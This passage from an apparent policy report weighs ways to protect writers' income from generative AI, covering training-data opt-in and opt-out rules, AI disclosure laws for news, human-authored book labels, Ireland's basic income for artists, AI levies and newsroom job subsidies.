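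AI companies have little reason to buy licences for writers' work if courts let them train on purchased or publicly available text without one. They might still pay for archives that aren't online, for fresh news and for legal certainty, but the market would be much smaller and would favour large publishers with valuable archives. Most writers' licence income therefore depends on whether the law requires AI companies to get permission before training on their work.

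### Opt-in and opt-out rules

European Union law lets companies copy text for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, which for online text must be done in a machine-readable way. Many lawyers and the EU's AI Act treat this exception as covering AI training. The Act also requires companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to respect these opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. Britain has no such exception for commercial data mining, so a company that copies whole books there to train a model generally needs permission.

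In December 2024, the British government proposed switching to an opt-out system. Musicians, authors and publishers campaigned against it, and only about 3% of those who answered the consultation's online survey supported it. Ministers then dropped the opt-out as their preferred option, and in March 2026 they published a report on copyright and AI without choosing a replacement.

The choice between an opt-out and an opt-in rule matters because many authors never respond. Suppose a country has 100,000 authors and only 20% ever fill in a form. Under an opt-out rule, AI companies can train on the work of at least 80,000 authors without paying. Under an opt-in rule, they can use the work of at most 20,000, so they have a strong reason to offer money to the rest.

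An opt-out is also difficult to apply to a book, because the author doesn't control the shops, libraries and pirate sites that hold copies. A newspaper can at least block crawlers from its own website, though it may lose readers as a result. Supporters of opt-outs answer that a central register could cover every copy of a book, and that asking permission for millions of works, many with untraceable owners, would be impractical. A register would help, but authors would still have to find out about it, and it would come too late for models that companies have already trained.

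The main argument against a strict opt-in is that companies can train their models in another country. Getty Images, the photo agency, dropped its British claim over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court also rejected its argument that the finished model was an illegal copy. Britain could apply its rules to any model sold there, wherever the company trained it, as the EU intends to do with its opt-out rule. This policy is riskier for a small market, because companies might withhold their newest models, but they would find it harder to ignore Britain and the EU together.

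Even a strict opt-in rule would mainly get writers paid for the use of their work. It would protect future sales only if enough writers refused to license their work and models trained without it were noticeably worse at writing.

### Disclosure in the news

Disclosure laws address future demand more directly, by letting readers choose journalism written by people. Russell and colleagues found that American newspapers rarely disclose AI use voluntarily.

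New York legislators introduced the NY FAIR News Act in early 2026. As introduced, the bill would require news organisations to label content that generative AI had substantially created, have an employee review it before publication, and tell their journalists how they use AI. Unions that represent journalists and screenwriters supported the bill, partly because it would limit publishers' ability to cut jobs or pay as a result of adopting AI. That limit might help writers more than the labelling rule, though it would be as hard to enforce as a union ban on AI-related layoffs.

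The bill's biggest legal problem is the First Amendment. American courts are very reluctant to let governments dictate what newspapers print, even when the required statement is true. News articles differ from advertising and product labels, where courts allow mandatory factual statements, though supporters can cite those as precedent. The rules on informing staff would probably be easier to defend because they regulate the employer rather than what it publishes.

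The EU's disclosure rule, Article 50 of the AI Act, took effect in August 2026. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception covers most of what a normal newspaper publishes. It gives publishers a reason to keep at least one editor, but it doesn't stop them from replacing reporters with AI.

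A stricter disclosure law could put honest newspapers at a disadvantage, because readers in experiments gave lower ratings to text labelled as AI-generated. A newspaper that hid its use of AI would avoid those lower ratings unless it was caught. Regulators could use detection software to choose which publishers to investigate, and then examine their editing records. This would work better than punishing publishers based on the software's results alone.

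### Labels for human-written books

Authors can also label their own work as human-written. In January 2025, the Authors Guild launched a "Human Authored" certification. An author declares that a person wrote the book, registers it in a public database and can then put the Guild's logo on the cover. The certification allows minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling. The scheme is voluntary, so it avoids the constitutional problem of compulsory labels.

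The Guild's label depends on authors telling the truth. The Guild owns the trademark and can withdraw permission to use it, but it first has to discover that an author lied. Drafts and notes are better evidence of how someone wrote a book than a detector's verdict, although someone determined to cheat could fake them too. Any such label also has to define how much AI use it allows. Most of the writing professionals in Bernoff's survey used AI in some way, so a label that banned every use would exclude them.

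Amazon could label AI books at little cost by showing customers the declarations it already collects from self-publishers. Authors who declared their AI books honestly would lose some sales, which would give dishonest authors more reason to lie. Customers would still know more than they do now, because Amazon doesn't show them any of these declarations.

A rough calculation suggests that even accurate labels would help human authors only modestly. In Reimers and Waldfogel's model, human-written books accounted for about 88% of the reading of 2025 releases. If labels led readers to move a quarter of their AI reading to human-written books, that share would rise to 91%, giving human authors about 3.4% more readers. Authors could gain more if readers paid extra for human-written books, but Abel and Johnson's experiment found little evidence that they would.

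These figures describe the current market. If AI books took half of all reading, the same shift would increase human authors' readership by 25%. A trusted label could therefore become much more valuable later, and building that trust would take years. But labels would do little for copywriters now or later, since few of their clients care who wrote the text.

### Ireland's basic income for artists

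Some governments could support writers without trying to change what readers buy. Ireland has tested this most thoroughly. From 2022, its Basic Income for the Arts pilot paid 2,000 artists €325 a week, or €16,900 a year. About one in ten of them were writers. The government chose the recipients at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants and followed 1,000 unsuccessful ones for comparison, so differences between the groups are good evidence of the payments' effects.

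Recipients' average monthly income from the arts rose by more than €500, while their income from other work fell by about €280. Evidently many of them used the payment to replace some of their other paid work with art. This is encouraging for novelists who have lost the copywriting that paid their rent, because the payment can replace that income.

The consultancy Alma Economics estimated for the government that the pilot produced €1.39 in benefits for every €1 it cost. That result depends heavily on the estimated value of recipients' improved wellbeing, which made up nearly €80 million of the roughly €100 million in benefits. Without it, the benefits would have been less than a third of the net cost of about €72 million. Wellbeing is a reasonable thing for a government to pay for, but €16,900 a year would probably also improve the wellbeing of people in other jobs, such as nursing or bus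 driving.

In early 2026, Ireland announced a successor to its pilot scheme, again paying 2,000 artists €325 a week, for three years at a time. Random selection leaves out most eligible artists, including some who need the money more than those selected. The government could choose by need or merit instead, but it would then spend more on administration and lose the comparison group that made the pilot informative.

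For writers, a more serious problem is that a basic income increases the amount of writing without increasing the number of readers. If AI has already led to three times as many new e-books, paying people to write more won't help anyone sell their books. The payment makes most sense as a way to keep people writing through a period, of unknown length, when they can't sell enough, and perhaps to replace the dull commercial jobs through which beginners used to learn.

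### Levies and hiring subsidies

AI companies could pay for public support for writers. In 2023, Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, proposed charging providers of generative AI a lump sum and giving the money to collecting societies, which would spend it on social and cultural support for human creators. Many European countries already have a similar system for private copying, in which a small charge on devices such as phones and printers goes to rights holders. In 2025, Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, suggested a 10% levy on large online platforms in general, not only on AI.

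Unlike a lawsuit or a licence, a levy doesn't require anyone to prove which books a company used. It can also reach writers who never registered their copyright. How much it helps depends on how the government divides the money. If a country charged 1% on $20 billion of AI sales, it would raise $200 million. Splitting that equally among a million writers, artists and musicians would give them $200 each. The same sum could instead give 10,000 of them $20,000 a year, slightly more than Ireland pays.

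Critics object that a levy would treat a company that buys licences the same as one that trains for free, and that customers, including writers who use AI, would pay much of it. A government could fix the first problem by letting companies deduct what they spend on licences. It would be harder to keep companies from passing the levy on to customers, but a 1% charge would add only about 20 cents to a $20 monthly subscription. Authors might also worry that politicians would treat a levy as a substitute for the right to refuse the use of their work for training, and they could reasonably insist on having both.

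Payments to writers for past use of their work in AI training compensate them, while commissions, library purchases and subsidised newsroom jobs preserve demand for writers, because someone has to hire or pay a writer to get the money. New York already subsidises newsroom jobs, although it designed the programme to help local news and not specifically to respond to AI. For three years from 2025, the state offers news organisations tax credits worth half of the first $50,000 of an employee's pay, up to a total of $30 million a year.

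At the maximum of $25,000 per job, the money covers 1,200 jobs, many of which publishers would have kept anyway. If they would have kept 1,100, the state would be spending $300,000 a year for each job it saved. Subsidising only additional jobs would avoid most of this waste, but it would not help a shrinking newspaper keep the reporters it has.
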